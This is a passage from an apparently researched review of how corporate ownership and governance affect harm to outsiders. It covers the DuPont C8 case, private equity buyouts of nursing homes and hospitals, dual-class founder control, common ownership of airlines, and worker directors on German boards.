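Both findings could be correct. A board that runs a company for years may treat its engineers well because it will still need them, whereas directors who are selling the company will soon be gone. But the evidence from the sales is more direct, because it shows what directors did with the power the statutes gave them. The research on patents relies on the inference that a law that only permits something changed daily work in laboratories. Many states also passed these statutes around the same time as antitakeover laws, so the patent research could have the same flaws that Karpoff and Wittry found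 in studies of antitakeover laws and patents.

Neither study of the statutes' benefits measured harm to outsiders. More patents and faster sales growth also please shareholders, so these results can't show whether directors would give up profit to benefit anyone else.

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, loosened the norm in a different way in 2019 when it published its members' pledge to serve all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked companies who had approved the decision to sign, then reviewed the documents of more than 130 listed companies that had joined. Two years after the pledge, most still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first. When shareholders filed proposals asking how the pledge would be carried out, companies generally replied that it required no changes. They also continued to pay directors largely in shares.

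Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge to serve all stakeholders had more environmental and labour violations than similar companies that did not. Signing is therefore poor evidence of good conduct. The finding doesn't show that the pledge made companies behave worse, since a company with a poor record has more reason to sign.

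### DuPont and C8

The studies so far mostly concern small changes at many companies. Shapira and Zingales's *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* uses one case to show how a company could do serious damage for decades without obviously failing its shareholders.

DuPont used the chemical C8, also known as PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. By the early 1960s its own researchers knew that C8 enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1984 the company found C8 in tap water near the plant but didn't tell the people who were drinking it. Executives met that year to discuss reducing emissions and decided to carry on as before.

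The matter came out after Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a stream that ran from a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999 and his lawyer obtained its internal documents. Local residents then brought a class action, which DuPont settled in 2004. The settlement paid for a panel of scientists, who found probable links between C8 and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

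Shapira and Zingales put DuPont's total cost at around a billion dollars, but they argue that polluting was still the profitable choice in 1984, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught. The long delay helps explain why. If DuPont could earn 10 per cent a year on its money, it needed to set aside only about $29 million in 1984 to pay $671 million in 2017. If its executives had thought there was a one-in-four chance of ever paying, the expected cost would have been about $7 million, even though the harm to people who became ill was no smaller.

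Shapira and Zingales used the internal documents to rule out ignorance, bad luck and poor governance as explanations. If they are right, making DuPont's managers more loyal to shareholders would not have helped, because the managers were already doing what was profitable. This is one case, and the calculation is a reconstruction that may not match how the executives reasoned. The case also can't show that a state-owned or family-owned DuPont would have behaved better. It does show that taking a long view is not enough to prevent harm, since even a patient investor could have made the same decision in 1984.

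### What the pressure is good for

Defenders of shareholder primacy argue that managers need to answer to someone, and that profit is a standard they can't easily evade. A manager who has to balance the interests of employees, customers and the climate can excuse almost any failure on one by pointing to another. The Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge gives this argument some support, because it promised to benefit all stakeholders without giving them a way to check whether companies did so.

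Pressure from shareholders can also reduce real waste. Alon Brav, Wei Jiang and Hyunseob Kim found that the factories of American companies targeted by activist hedge funds became more productive over the next few years. Factories that the companies sold afterwards also improved under their new owners. This is a better result for society than the one Acemoglu and colleagues found for business graduates, whose companies earned more without producing more. But workers gained little, since their pay stagnated while their productivity rose.

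Scrutiny from stock analysts may even make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, especially where unions are rare and the company's own governance is weak. Their managers are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts set a target that tempts managers to cut corners, but they also ask about accidents that might otherwise go unnoticed. This finding and Caskey and Ozel's can therefore both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Larger and more prominent companies may also attract more attention from both analysts and safety inspectors, which could explain part of the link.

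Some activist investors want less pollution rather than more profit. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that plants owned by companies these investors targeted cut their toxic releases, greenhouse gas emissions and cancer-causing pollution. The plants did this by spending more on pollution controls, without cutting production, and the air within a mile of them improved. Activists may pick companies that were about to clean up anyway, but the study found evidence, after testing for several forms of selection, that companies were responding to specific demands. If that is right, the threat that makes managers cut wages or close a wasteful factory can also make them install filters, provided that people who want filters hold enough of the votes.

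## Do firms behave differently when they are listed on a stock market or owned by private equity?

Companies tend to behave differently once they list on a stock market or a private equity fund buys them, but neither change makes them consistently better or worse for other people. More patients died at some nursing homes after private equity funds bought them, while fewer workers got hurt at some factories after such a purchase. The most promising explanation is that a strong profit motive does most damage where customers can't judge what they are getting and the government pays for it, and can help where poor quality or pollution costs the owner money.

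### What changes with the owner

A company lists by letting anyone buy its shares on a stock exchange, usually through an initial public offering (IPO). Listing gives it access to cheaper capital but spreads out its ownership. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, report that the median listed American company in their data had 1,210 shareholders and a chief executive who owned 0.66 per cent of it. Among larger private (unlisted) companies, 94 per cent had fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder usually ran the business. A listed company must also publish its accounts, and its managers see a new share price every trading day. Dissatisfied shareholders can sell their shares instead of trying to change the company.

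A private equity fund concentrates ownership again. It collects money from investors such as pension funds and buys whole companies, borrowing much of the price. The purchased company normally has to repay that debt. The fund controls the board, gives the company's managers a large stake in the profits and plans to sell within several years. The managers don't have to meet analysts' quarterly forecasts, but they do have to make the company attractive to a buyer. According to *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016), defenders of private equity think that debt and an attentive owner cure managerial waste, while critics expect cost-cutting that hurts customers and employees.

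### Do listed companies invest less?

If managers of listed companies sacrifice the future to please the stock market, they should invest less than managers of similar private companies. Asker and colleagues tested this with data on almost 100,000 private American companies from 2001 to 2011. They paired each listed company with the private company closest in size in the same industry, and kept the pair only if the larger was less than twice the size of the smaller.

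The private companies added fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, worth 6.8 per cent of their total assets each year, compared with 3.7 per cent at the listed ones. The private companies also responded more to investment opportunities, which Asker and colleagues measured by sales growth. When sales growth was 10 percentage points higher, private companies invested an extra 1.2 per cent of their assets and listed companies an extra 0.3 per cent.

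Managers who wanted to avoid effort could produce the same pattern. To test this, Asker and colleagues compared industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news with industries where they hardly react, and where managers therefore gain little by cutting investment to raise this quarter's earnings. The gap between listed and private companies appeared only in the industries where prices react strongly. They also followed 90 companies that listed only to let existing owners sell shares, not to raise money for the business. Investment fell after those listings too, although the owners may have chosen to sell because they expected growth to slow.

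Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, found the opposite among American natural gas producers. Across 74,670 drilling projects, private companies' drilling responded 60 per cent less to changes in the gas price than listed companies' did. When shale gas was discovered in a county, listed producers increased their drilling there by 80.5 per cent, while private producers on average did not increase theirs. Private producers sold 63 per cent of their shale tracts to listed companies and 5 per cent to other private companies. According to an earlier version of the paper, a shale well cost between $2.5 million and $5 million, compared with about $800,000 for an ordinary well, so private producers probably couldn't raise the money.

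The gas price is a clearer measure of opportunity than sales growth. No single producer sets it, and all of them sell the same product and hire similar contractors to drill, whereas a company's sales may be growing because of its own earlier investment. Matching on size also produces an unusual sample. Listed companies are generally so much larger than private ones that 71 per cent of the matched listed companies came from the smallest tenth of the stock market. Asker and colleagues found similarly weak responses in nine-tenths of listed companies, but the largest tenth responded to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did.

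Still, both results could be right about the industries they cover. Listing makes capital cheaper but also puts managers under pressure from the share price. Gas drilling needs a lot of outside capital, and Asker and colleagues point out that gas producers' share prices react less than most to earnings news. Gas producers should therefore benefit a lot from listing, with little distortion of their decisions.

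The difference between listed and private companies can also change within an industry. *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry* (Song, 2025) studied about 356,000 wells drilled from 2010 to 2023. Listed and private companies responded similarly to oil prices until prices collapsed in 2014–15. From 2016 onwards, a $1 rise in the oil price went with 2.9 per cent more drilling by private companies but only 1.5 per cent more by listed ones. Investors had started to demand "capital discipline", meaning they wanted cash paid out instead of spent on more drilling. They had good reason, since a dollar invested in the sector's shares at the start of 2010 had grown to only $1.19 by the end of 2019, compared with $3.01 for large American companies. Song suspects that listed companies also held back to avoid driving up the cost of rigs and crews. The restraint has apparently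 lasted. Reuters' *Private firms spearhead global shale push as US public operators stay home* (2026) describes private companies leading the expansion into foreign shale.

So stock market pressure encouraged drilling in one decade and discouraged it in the next. And lower investment isn't always bad for outsiders, since an oil company that drills fewer wells will probably pollute less.

### Research and inventors after an IPO

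Asker and colleagues' data on private companies did not include research spending, where short-sightedness might do most damage, but tax returns do. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018), Kawano, Patel and Rao report that listed American companies accounted for 30 per cent of sales in their sample but 60 per cent of research and development. After an IPO, the share of a company's investment budget that went to research rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Kawano and colleagues caution that companies may list because they already plan to do more research. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the stock market makes companies give up on long-term investment overall.

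*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) examines what companies get for the money by comparing those that completed an IPO with those that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw might be worse to begin with, so Bernstein used swings in the NASDAQ, a technology-heavy American stock index, as an instrumental variable. After filing, a company spends some weeks offering its shares to investors. If the index falls during those weeks, the company is much more likely to call off the sale. Two similar companies can end up with different owners because one filed just before the index fell.

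An ordinary stock market dip probably affects a company's inventions years later only by causing it to cancel its listing, but a crash might also affect them by hurting customers and lenders. Almost a third of the IPOs abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were from 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013).

The quality of companies' patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40 per cent in the five years after an IPO. It did not fall at companies that stayed private. The 2011 version of Bernstein's study gave a figure of 50 per cent. Asker and colleagues note that the number of patents did not change. Skilled inventors left after the IPO and those who stayed became less productive, but the companies also hired new inventors and bought innovations.

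This is compatible with the tax data, because a company can spend more on research while choosing safer projects. Society may not have lost the inventions either, since the people who left may have produced them somewhere else. For AI developers that go public, as Anthropic has set out to do, the departures may matter more than the patents, because employees, including those who work on safety, have less reason to stay once they can sell their shares.

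### Who pollutes more?

Shive and Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, measured harm to outsiders directly, using American data on greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies polluted less than listed companies and were less likely to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies owned by funds did not differ from listed ones.

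Fund-owned companies resembled listed companies rather than independent ones, so quarterly earnings targets don't seem to be the whole problem. This suggests that a strong focus on financial returns matters, whether it comes from the stock market or a fund. Independent owners may also care more about their neighbours or their family name. Shive and Forster controlled for industry, location and many company characteristics, including size and output according to Roddel's *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows*, but owners who dislike pollution may also tend to avoid outside investors.

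Listed companies with more mutual fund ownership and larger boards emitted less, which Shive and Forster read as a sign that closer oversight helps reduce emissions. Outside attention also seems to affect what listed companies disclose. Bocconi University's *Pressuring extraction companies to be more transparent* describes research on fracking in which listed companies responded to public pressure to disclose their chemicals, while private companies were less forthcoming.

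*Firm Ownership and Pollution*, a theoretical paper, gives a reason to expect listed companies to be cleaner. Suppose a factory does $1 million of damage, spread evenly over a town of 1,000 people, and a filter that would prevent it costs $600,000. A sole owner who lived in the town would have to pay $600,000 to spare herself $1,000 of damage, so she would not buy the filter. A resident who owned a thousandth of the factory would pay $600 to avoid the same $1,000, so he would vote for it. A shareholder who owns a fraction *a* of the company and shares the damage equally with everyone in a population of N will act as though s, the weight on outside harm, were 1/(aN). If he owns 1/N of the company, s is 1, and he wants what is best for society.

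The argument in *Firm Ownership and Pollution* applies only if small shareholders live with the damage and have a real say in the decision. For greenhouse gases, N is about eight billion, so even someone who owns a millionth of a company would have an s of only 1/8,000. That may be why Shive and Forster's results don't match the prediction. The prediction might be more accurate for pollution of a local river, if the people who live beside the river own the shares.

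### Nursing homes, hospitals and colleges

Private equity funds owned less than 1 per cent of American skilled nursing homes in 2005 and 9 per cent in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). In *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, comparing the same homes before and after a fund bought them so that lasting differences between homes would not distort the result.

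Fund-owned homes also took in lower-risk patients after the purchase, which would make the homes look safer than they were. Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by using the distance between patients and homes as an instrumental variable. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and living slightly closer to a fund-owned home probably has little to do with how ill they are.

In their 2021 summary, Gupta and colleagues estimated that private equity ownership raised short-term deaths by 10 per cent, or 20,150 lives lost over twelve years. A later version, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, puts the increase at 11 per cent but gives no total in its summary, and describes the effects as nuanced, with bad outcomes for a subset of patients. This caution is warranted, since the distance-based estimate applies only to patients who chose a home because it was near. Multiplying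 it by every patient in every fund-owned home could give a badly wrong total. Fund-owned homes also had fewer nurses and complied less with care standards, which makes the increase in deaths easier to explain.

Long-term residents seem to have fared worse too. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* compared fund-owned homes with other for-profit homes between 2012 and 2018. Before adjustment for other differences, emergency visits that good routine care can often prevent rose by 13.1 per cent relative to the other homes, and hospital stays of the same kind rose by 10.4 per cent. The comparison homes were also run for profit, so the profit motive alone can't explain the gap. The explanation must involve the strength of that motive, the debt, the new managers or the particular homes that funds picked.

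Hospitals show a similar pattern. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans*, a review, reports that Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) found a 25.4 per cent rise in events such as falls and infections among Medicare patients at hospitals after private equity bought them, compared with other hospitals. In a 2025 follow-up, Kannan and colleagues compared 49 purchased hospitals with 293 similar ones. According to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *New analyses highlight gaps and emerging risks of health care consolidation*, the purchased hospitals cut spending on emergency and intensive-care staff by 16–18 per cent, and deaths in their emergency departments rose by 13 per cent, or seven per 10,000 visits.

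Deaths in intensive care did not change significantly, although those units had also lost staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that the purchased hospitals transferred more patients elsewhere, especially sicker ones, so some deaths may have happened at other hospitals. Transfers should also have reduced the deaths recorded in emergency departments, which makes the rise there more worrying.

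For-profit colleges are the third example. Eaton, Howell and Yannelis (2020), in *When Investor Incentives and Consumer Interests Diverge*, studied 88 private equity deals involving 994 schools. After a buyout, tuition and student debt rose, while graduation rates, loan repayment and graduates' earnings fell. Changes in who enrolled did not fully explain these worse results. For-profit schools get around 90 per cent of their revenue from federal grants and federally guaranteed loans, according to an earlier summary of the research. When the government raised the limit on student loans, schools owned by private equity captured more of the extra aid than other schools did.

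### Safer workplaces, cleaner kitchens and fewer toxic chemicals

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after other buyouts, in which funds bought listed American companies. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11–15 per cent. Safety inspectors also recorded fewer violations. Job cuts were concentrated at sites where injuries were already relatively rare, which suggests that companies did not reduce recorded injuries merely by outsourcing dangerous jobs.

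A 2018 version of the study found that injuries did not fall at companies that were already private when a fund bought them. It links the improvement at listed companies to relief from short-term market pressure, which fits the previous section's evidence that injuries are higher at companies that only just meet their earnings forecasts. Funds also had something to gain from safety, since companies where injuries fell further were more likely to go public later.

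Bernstein and Sheen (2014), in *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, used Florida health inspections to study restaurant chains that private equity funds bought between 2002 and 2012. After a buyout, the restaurants became cleaner, safer and better maintained, while menu prices fell and staff numbers dropped slightly. The improvement was stronger at outlets the chain owned, where the fund had more control, than at outlets run by independent franchisees under the same name. If the funds had merely picked chains with good prospects, both kinds of outlet should have improved equally.

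*Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (Bellon, 2022) found that private equity ownership in the oil and gas industry reduced the use of toxic chemicals by 70 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions, as measured by satellite, by 50 per cent. But when a legal change reduced the risk of environmental liability on federal and Native American land, companies owned by private equity funds polluted more there. An earlier version of the paper found this increase only when the fund was not close to selling the company, presumably because a buyer would have worried about inheriting the pollution.

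### When does a stronger profit motive do harm?

In the model at the start, a private equity fund need not change s. It can make managers respond more strongly to whatever affects profit, including fines, lost customers and subsidies. If so, the effects of private equity ownership should depend on how much poor quality or pollution costs the owner.

| What the fund bought | Who mainly pays | What bad conduct costs the owner | After the purchase |
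|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Government | Little, as frail patients can't easily compare homes or move | More deaths |
| For-profit colleges | Government, through grants and loans | Little, as students learn what a degree is worth years later | More debt, fewer graduates |
| Emergency departments | Government and insurers | Little, as patients can't shop around | More deaths |
| Restaurants | Customers | Lost customers and failed inspections | Cleaner restaurants |
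| Oil and gas wells, high liability risk | Fuel buyers | Fines, cleanups and a lower sale price | Fewer toxic chemicals |
| Oil and gas wells, low liability risk | Fuel buyers | Little | More pollution |

It is easy to sort a handful of industries into this pattern once the results are known, and hospitals and restaurants also differ in many other ways. Bellon's comparison is the most convincing part of the evidence, because the industry and the type of owner stayed the same while liability changed. It also fits the extra pollution at weak subsidiaries after *Bestfoods*.

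Lenders respond to liability too, which matters here because buyouts involve so much debt. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon studied a 1996 American law that reduced lenders' liability for cleaning up their borrowers' property. The affected borrowers polluted more and cut their investment in pollution controls by 14.7 per cent.

Newer studies of health care fit the idea less well. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital stays among Medicare patients after funds bought their doctors' practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits. The government was paying here too, and few patients can judge a doctor's skill. It may help that patients see the same doctor repeatedly and can leave if unhappy, or a practice may have less to gain from cutting staff than a hospital does.

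How the government pays also matters. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, studied 66 hospital purchases and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. After a purchase, the hospitals' share of Medicaid births fell by 12 per cent. Medicaid usually pays hospitals less than private insurers do, so a hospital seeking more profit has a reason to attract other patients. Owners may be tempted to take in more people and spend less on each if a subsidy is generous, or to avoid those people if it is low.

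Workplace safety improved after buyouts only at companies that had previously been listed. If injuries are expensive, stronger profit incentives should have made already-private companies safer too. The formerly listed companies therefore seem to have improved more because they no longer had to meet quarterly targets than because their new owners pushed harder for profit.

Some harm is also very hard for outsiders to see. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively, causing addiction and overdoses whose social cost far exceeds any legal liability. Regulators can measure chimney emissions much more easily than they can judge a sales campaign. If the reconciling idea is right, listed companies and private equity funds would both be most dangerous when making decisions like these, and a new owner's good record on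 visible harms would be least reassuring here.

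## Does it matter whether founders, large funds or employees hold the votes?

Who holds the votes matters mostly when they have enough to win. A founder with a majority can protect a long-term plan or ignore everyone else. Large funds may influence prices and environmental policies at many companies at once, though economists dispute how much. German employees with a third of the seats on their company's board don't seem to have gained higher wages. Most of this research measures share prices, fares or pay, so it is less useful than the pollution studies for understanding harm to people outside the company.

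### How a founder keeps a majority

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder owns 15 million that carry ten votes each, and other investors own 85 million that carry one vote each. The founder has 150 million of the 235 million votes, or 64 per cent, but gets only 15 per cent of the profits. She could keep a majority with just over 9 per cent of the shares.

Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, report that about 10 per cent of American companies going public in 2000 had dual-class shares, compared with about 35 per cent in 2025. When the rocket company SpaceX listed in June 2026, Elon Musk had about 42 per cent of the cash-flow rights and more than 80 per cent of the votes.

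The less of the company a founder owns, the less of her own money she loses when it gives up profit. At the chemical company from the first section, moving from low to medium care costs $10 million in profit and prevents $40 million of outside harm. Suppose the founder would give up 5 cents of her own money to spare strangers a dollar of damage, so preventing this harm is worth $2 million to her. If she owned 15 per cent of the company, she would lose $1.5 million and choose medium care, but if she owned half, she would lose $5 million and choose low care. The weight on outside harm, s, is her personal concern (0.05) divided by her stake, which is 0.33 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

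Unfortunately, the same arithmetic applies to a $40 million corporate jet. The jet costs her $6 million if she owns 15 per cent of the company and $20 million if she owns half. If she values it at $10 million, she will buy it only if she owns less than a quarter.

### What investors pay for these companies

In an ordinary company, a bigger stake brings both a larger share of the profits and more votes, so researchers can't easily separate their effects. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, studied dual-class companies, where some shares carry more votes than others. Companies were worth more when insiders had larger cash-flow rights and less when insiders had more votes, as one would expect if investors worried that insiders would use their control to get perks such as private jets at the company's expense.

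To deal with selection, the study used features that help predict a dual-class structure, such as whether the company is named after a person. The estimates were similar but less certain. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this solves the problem, because a company named after a person probably has a founder or family involved, which can affect its value directly. They note that only the benefit of larger cash-flow rights held under all of the study's methods.

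The value of dual-class companies relative to single-class ones also seems to fall with age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that had listed within two years of them and had similar assets and profitability. They measured value by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. At the end of the year they listed, dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20 and their matches 2.81, a premium of about 14 per cent. The premium then shrank and had become a discount seven to nine years after listing.

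The early premium was concentrated in companies with relatively young founders in top management. The later fall in value was sharpest where the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake had widened. This fits the idea that a founder's vision is most useful early, while the temptation to misuse control grows as she sells shares. But Cremers and colleagues warn that investors may have been so keen on some companies that the founders could demand both a high price and extra votes. The premium would then fade as the excitement did, even if the votes had no effect.

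Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, used difference-in-differences to compare companies that adopted dual-class shares between 1971 and 2022 with companies that stayed single-class. The adopters' Tobin's q rose by 0.21 in the year of the switch, but the gain had essentially disappeared ten years later. Their number of patents also rose, and it stayed higher.

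The two groups had followed similar trends before the switch, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of different companies. However, a founder may ask for more votes just when she has a promising project. Her company's value and patents could then rise even if the extra votes had no effect.

### Protecting a plan or escaping a check

Defenders of dual-class shares argue that founders need protection to do their best work. Kim and colleagues describe a founder who puts years of effort into something useful only inside her own company. Once she has finished, shareholders may prefer to replace her with someone who takes fewer perks. If she expects this, she will put in less effort. Permanent control removes the threat, and the lasting rise in patents is consistent with this account.

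Critics point out that a structure that protects a founder with good judgement also protects one whose judgement is bad or becomes bad. In 2025 Musk asked for more control of Tesla, which has a single class of shares, because he was uncomfortable about "building a robot army here and then being ousted". His supporters can see this as a reason to protect him, while others can see it as a reason to keep the power to dismiss him.

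One compromise is a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set time unless the other shareholders vote to keep them. Cremers and colleagues think their results support such a vote seven years after listing. Only about 20 per cent of companies end the extra votes voluntarily within a decade.

Kim and colleagues warn that sunset clauses may lead founders to invest less effort in their companies, because they expect to lose control. When companies without such a clause gave up dual-class shares, their value fell at first, but there was no visible fall at companies with one. They suggest that companies with a clause had less value to lose because their founders had invested less effort. Another possible explanation is that founders who accept a sunset clause differ from those who refuse.

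Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives last longer at dual-class companies, as they should if the extra votes mainly kept founders in their jobs. Among chief executives who were in charge at the listing and later stepped down, the average stay was 3.95 years at dual-class companies and 4.66 at others. Adams and Ferreira also discuss research by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, which found that boards of companies backed by venture capital replaced chief executives about equally often under both structures. However, single-class companies were twice as likely to be acquired, and chief executives can also lose their jobs that way.

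But a founder can hand over the chief executive's job and still choose the directors. In Cremers and colleagues' data, 88 per cent of founders who were managers when their dual-class company listed still had a leadership role eight years later, sometimes only as a director, compared with 76 per cent at single-class companies. We therefore can't judge how much power founders have kept from turnover among chief executives.

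None of this research measured harm to people outside the company. A founder's company may have a high share price because her plan is good or because she is shifting costs onto other people. If the price is low, she may be wasting money on private jets or spending it to reduce river pollution.

### Funds that own every competitor

Asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard invest other people's savings and usually cast the votes that come with the shares. Like the founder, they have a much larger share of the votes than of the profits, since most of the gains go to the savers. They often hold large stakes in several competing companies, which economists call common ownership.

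Suppose two airlines each earn $100 million on a route. If the first cuts its fares, its profit rises to $120 million and its rival's falls to $60 million. Someone who owns only the first airline wants the cut. A fund that owns 5 per cent of both would gain $1 million from one and lose $2 million from the other, so it would prefer high fares. The first airline's managers won't cut fares if they value each dollar of their rival's profit at more than 50 cents of their own.

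Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that fares on an American air route tended to rise when common ownership of the airlines serving it increased. According to an earlier version, *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017), fares on the average route were 3–7 per cent higher than they would have been with separate owners.

The earlier version also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another asset manager. The deal increased common ownership more on some routes than on others, and airline shares were such a small part of it that expected fares probably didn't motivate the purchase. This method implied that common ownership raised fares by 10–12 per cent overall, and that the deal itself raised them by about half a per cent. The funds wouldn't have needed to give managers any instructions, because managers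 can enjoy the quiet life that Bertrand and Mullainathan described if the largest shareholders never press for tougher competition.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disagreed in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. According to their summary, they first replaced the real owners with fake ones but kept the real market shares, and the measure was still linked to fares. The link disappeared when they kept the real owners and held market shares fixed. They concluded that the original result came from market shares, which can move with fares for many other reasons.

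They also questioned how much control the funds had. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and shareholders of a bankrupt company may have little say in running it. The link weakened a lot when they accounted for this. It was no longer statistically significant when they assumed that shareholders influence managers by threatening to sell instead of by voting.

In their reply, *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022) identified a flaw in the test with fixed market shares. If two airlines each carry half of a route's passengers and one leaves, the test sets the departing airline's share to zero but keeps the other's at 50 per cent, although it now carries everyone. The measure therefore changes whenever an airline enters or leaves, even if no airline's ownership does. They instead tracked ownership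 changes only among airlines that stayed on the route, and found a stronger link with fares than before.

The reply is convincing about this flaw, but it doesn't settle how much control funds have over a bankrupt airline or how they use it. *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025) reviews studies of airlines, banks, drug companies and venture capital that found weaker competition. Tecu also co-wrote the airline research. *Common Ownership and Perceived Competition Networks* (Tian, 2026) calls the evidence mixed. Common owners would clearly gain from higher fares, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

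Higher fares hurt customers, who can choose not to fly. Common ownership could even help people who can't avoid the harm a company causes. If a fund owns the same percentage of the chemical company and of the businesses that suffer half of its pollution damage, an s of 0.5 best serves the fund's financial interest. The Meta shareholder in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* made a similar argument and lost.

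### Funds and environmental scores

Some funds have pushed companies to behave better. In *Do institutional investors drive corporate social responsibility?*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2019) found that companies in 41 countries had higher environmental and social scores when institutions such as pension funds and asset managers owned more of their shares. Further tests suggested that the investors caused at least some of the difference. Scores improved after events that showed such improvements could be profitable, which points to a financial motive, but investors seemed to have social motives too.

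A better rating doesn't always mean less harm. Ratings can reward policies and disclosure. The research on earnings targets found that highly rated companies increased their pollution more when they were struggling to meet a forecast.

The pressure has also proved easy to reverse, at least in the United States. BlackRock supported 47 per cent of shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues in its 2021 voting year and about 4 per cent in 2024. It said that many of the newer proposals were too prescriptive or lacked economic merit, so its own priorities may have changed less than its votes did. But political pressure was also growing. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal production and raise prices. All three firms denied the accusation.

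The lawsuit applies the theory behind the airline research to climate policy. If the states are right, common ownership raised electricity prices and reduced pollution, and whether that was good depends on how much weight one gives to each.

### Workers on German boards

German law gives employees of many companies seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Until August 1994, all but a few stock corporations had to give a third of these seats to workers. A reform then exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep their worker directors.

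In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared companies founded shortly before and after the law changed. This largely avoids the usual problem that companies with worker directors may have owners who already favour workers. An owner who had founded a company in early 1994 could not use the new law to drop its worker directors later. To check that companies founded in different years didn't differ for other reasons, Jäger and colleagues made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules stayed the same.

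They found no effect on wages, pay differences between workers or the labour share. Having worker directors did not reduce investment and, if anything, increased it. Economists had feared that companies would invest less if owners expected workers to take the returns. An earlier version of the paper stated the increase more firmly, so it is less certain that investment rose than that it didn't fall.

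The simplest explanation is that a third of the seats is not enough to win a vote. On a board of nine, the six shareholder representatives can outvote the three workers whenever the six agree, and the workers need at least two of them to form a majority. The workers can still ask questions and pass on information, which may build trust and could help explain why investment didn't suffer.

Another possibility is that unions had already won whatever worker directors might have demanded. But Jäger and colleagues found no larger effect on wages in industries where union agreements covered fewer workers, which counts against this. Employees may also have more influence outside the boardroom than in it, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they threatened to leave.

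The study can't show what would happen if workers had a majority, and it didn't measure harm to people outside the company. Workers who live near a factory might vote for pollution filters, or oppose them if they feared for their jobs.

### How much power, and whose

How many votes a shareholder has probably matters more than who the shareholder is, until they have enough to win a vote alone, when who they are matters more. In the example at the start of this section, suppose investors propose a costly safety measure and 90 per cent of the shares the founder doesn't own vote for it. Those shares make up 76.5 per cent of the company but carry only 33 per cent of the votes, so the founder can defeat the proposal alone. If she favours the measure, she can adopt it even if every other shareholder opposes it.

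Founder control should therefore lead to more extreme results, both good and bad, than control by scattered shareholders. Neither a fund nor a worker director can do much against a founder with most of the votes. For harm to outsiders, the argument is still mainly theoretical, because no study here compares the harm companies do when a founder, a group of funds or employees hold the deciding vote.

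## Do nonprofits, foundation-owned firms and benefit corporations pursue different aims?

Nonprofits, foundation-owned firms and benefit corporations sometimes behave differently from ordinary companies, but less often than their stated purposes suggest. American hospitals seem to cut some unprofitable care after they become for-profit, yet nonprofit hospitals in California sought newly profitable patients as eagerly as for-profit ones did. Danish companies controlled by foundations have stable owners and little debt, but we can't infer much from that about how they treat outsiders. There is hardly any evidence on how public benefit corporations (PBCs) behave.

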